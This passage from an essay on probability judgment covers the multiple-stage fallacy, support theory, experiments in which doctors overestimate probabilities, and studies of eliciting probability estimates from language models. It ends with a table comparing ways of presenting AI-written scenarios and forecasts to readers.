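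This procedure is a proposal for scenarios that models write. The arithmetic is certain, and estimating one part first reduced errors in the health survey about heart attacks. But the survey doesn't show that readers can make good estimates for six steps and all their alternatives.

### Too many steps and too many routes

Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* warns against long stories, but he has also criticized breaking an outcome into steps to make it look unlikely, which he calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each. Multiplying these gives 1.6%, and Silver's forecast was 2%.

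By late March, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, but prediction markets implied about 74%. According to Yudkowsky, Silver had probably not imagined how strong a candidate Trump would have to be to get that far. Other people who use the method forget that some stages are optional. They also tend to give middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make any outcome look impossible.

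The last problem affects the night bus story. If each of its six steps were really 95% likely, the whole story would be 74% likely. A reader who was reluctant to rate any step above 85% would get 38% by multiplying her estimates, although each was only 10 points too low.

Trump's nomination doesn't prove that Silver's overall forecast was unreasonable. If Silver had used 74% for the last two stages combined and kept 50% for each of the first four, his forecast would have been 4.6%, which is almost three times as high but still very unlikely. To get a much higher number, he would have needed higher odds for the early stages too.

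Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct if each probability takes the earlier steps into account, so Yudkowsky goes too far when he recommends never using this method. His worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that frozen bodies could one day be revived. Kaufman replied that he had taken the earlier steps into account, and that he had left out other routes to revival because he thought them much less likely. In the discussion that followed, someone who had taken part in a forecasting tournament recalled that its best forecasters broke questions into steps all the time. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that the method can work for skilled forecasters.

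The reference entry *multiple stage fallacy* adds that people who have read about the conjunction fallacy may be especially persuaded by arguments that split an outcome into stages. They have learned to distrust long chains of events, and a list of stages makes any outcome look like such a chain.

Adding up the routes to an event can cause the opposite error. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) argues that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves, and that an event seems more probable when its description lists what it includes. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" seems more likely than "death from an accident", though the two are the same event. These details are alternatives joined by "or", and the shorter description already covers them, so listing them doesn't change the true probability, whereas adding steps to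 a story lowers it.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found this effect among doctors. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital physicians. Half estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same list plus three diagnoses, including appendicitis, that "none of the above" had covered in the shorter list. The first group gave "none of the above" 50%, while the second group's estimates for the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" totaled 69%. The estimate for gastroenteritis was 31% in the first group and 16% in the second.

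The long list may have reminded doctors of conditions they had overlooked, but that can't explain the results of a second experiment. In it, 52 experts each estimated the chance that a heart attack patient's survival time would fall within one of four periods, which together covered every possibility. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164% rather than 100%. Each average was also higher than the rate in the medical literature.

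Readers of a scenario are in the same position as these experts, because a scenario describes one possibility in full and omits the others. Redelmeier and colleagues suggest describing the alternatives in equal detail. For example, a reader of the night bus story could ask the model for an equally detailed story in which the buses survive. Redelmeier and colleagues did not test this on AI outputs, so it is also a proposal.

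A list of routes can also mislead someone who estimates each one separately. The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* points out that small overestimates add up. If an outcome has eight separate routes, each with a 3% chance, the total is 24%. A reader who gives each route 6% gets 48%.

Changing the scale doesn't solve this. *Medicine in words and numbers* found estimates that added up to more than 100% whether people answered in words, numbers or both. Tversky and Koehler found a smaller excess for frequencies than for probabilities, which is another reason to ask for counts.

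Giving readers a probability for each way an event could happen can make them judge the event less likely. In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) told people that the chance of catching an infection from a flea bite was 58%. Some people also saw the chance for each of seven kinds of flea, such as 8% or 10%, and on average they judged infection less likely than the others did. Most still answered close to 58%, but a few gave very low answers, sometimes because they had averaged the small numbers instead of adding them. The effect did not appear among people who mentioned the 58% when explaining their answers. A model that lists percentages for several routes should therefore state the total clearly beside them.

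People are more consistent when they judge an outcome and its opposite. When Redelmeier and colleagues asked medical students about the same heart attack patient, one group gave him a 78% chance of surviving his hospital stay and another gave him a 21% chance of dying, for a total of 99%. This suggests asking about the outcome before the story. A reader who thinks the night buses have a 60% chance of ending could then ask in what share of those cases they would end exactly as the model describes. If her answer is 63%, the story has a 38% chance (63% of 60%), the same as before. Asking in this order prevents her from rating the story as more likely than its outcome, but it also remains untested as a remedy for AI-written scenarios.

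### Asking a model for several estimates

A reader can also ask the model for probabilities. One popular idea is to ask for several estimates and average them, because the average of a person's repeated guesses can be more accurate than a single guess. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models for either one estimate or five estimates with weights. The main experiment covered six setups, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

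One question was about Tomasz, a keen hiker who records every bird he sees. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2% chance that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. When asked for five estimates, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%. Because all five came from one reply, they were much closer to one opinion with a range around it than to five independent opinions.

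Jhang planned 45 tests in advance, some to look for a bias and others to compare the two formats. Only 11 gave a result in a clear direction. In the largest, asking for five estimates increased gpt-oss-120b's error by about 10 percentage points when the model was told what had happened and then asked how likely it was. Claude's error on the same test shrank by about 4 points. Asking for five estimates had no confirmed effect on conjunction judgments in any model.

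In later experiments with other models, Jhang found that asking for weights increased the average error on one kind of probability problem by 2.75 points. The error was almost the same whether or not the researcher then used those weights in the average, so the increase came from asking for them. A short instruction to work through the calculation nearly eliminated the error, but these problems, unlike forecasts, contained all the necessary numbers.

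Asking for related probabilities together had a small effect. Jhang asked for the probabilities of A, B, "A and B" and "A or B", either in separate conversations or in one. In four of the setups, asking in one conversation lowered the estimate for "A and B", relative to B alone, by 2.3 to 3.4 points. This is a change in the average gap, so it doesn't show that fewer answers broke the conjunction rule. In two of the four setups, the average estimate for "A and B" was already lower than the one for B.

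Models can also give a set of alternatives a higher total probability when asked about each one separately. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), two models judged questions where exactly one of three labels applied. When asked about "A or B", Jev gave a probability about 14 points lower than the sum of its separate estimates for A and B, and Qwen3.8-27B gave one about 4 points lower. Adding up a model's separate estimates for each route to an outcome may therefore give too high a total, as it does with people's estimates.

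### The formats compared

In the table, "proposal" means that the evidence comes from other tasks or from arithmetic, not from readers judging text that a model wrote.

| Format | Problem it addresses | Evidence | Tested on model outputs? | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links to sources | Readers accept wrong answers | Kim and colleagues: acceptance of wrong answers fell from 78% to 68% | Yes | Most readers don't open them, and the sources may be irrelevant |
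| Highlighting contradictions | A wrong answer looks well supported | Kim and colleagues: readers accepted fewer wrong answers with contradictory explanations | Only contradictions that arose by chance; highlighting is a proposal | A false story may be consistent |
| Arguments for both sides | The model gives only one side | Si and colleagues: helped when the model was wrong, harmed when it was right | Yes, with an old model | Makes true claims look doubtful |
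| Debate before a person | A single adviser misleads | Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues: accuracy rose by 7 and 16 points | Yes | Style and speaking order affect the verdict |
| Debate before a weaker model | Human judges are expensive | Carro and colleagues: mixed results | Yes | Can lower accuracy |
| Wording that matches the model's internal confidence | Readers can't tell guesses from knowledge | Steyvers and colleagues: better calibration and discrimination | Yes | The model's own confidence may be wrong |
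| Feedback after each answer | Readers keep trusting a bad adviser | Jones and colleagues: readers learned to resist it | Yes | Forecasts give no quick feedback |
| Telling the model to be accurate | The model invents evidence | Costello and colleagues: the rise in belief shrank by two-thirds | Yes | True facts can still be one-sided |
| Counts or bets | Readers miss that one case includes another | Tversky and Kahneman: fewer errors | Proposal | Counts help less when readers see only one version |
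| Step by step, then other routes | Readers confuse a story with its outcome | Arithmetic, and the health survey | Proposal | Hesitant estimates make the story look too unlikely |
| Outcome first, then the story's share of it | A vivid story seems likelier than its outcome | Redelmeier and colleagues: estimates for two opposites added up to 99% | Proposal | Readers may overlook some routes to the outcome |
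| An equally detailed alternative | Readers overrate the one possibility they see | Redelmeier and colleagues: longer lists lowered estimates for each diagnosis | Proposal | Listing many alternatives can inflate their total |
| Five estimates from one model | A single estimate may be biased | Jhang: no consistent benefit | Yes, on models' own estimates | Can increase error |
| Related probabilities in one conversation | A model's estimates conflict | Jhang: small change in the average gap | Yes, on models' own estimates | Consistent estimates can still be wrong |
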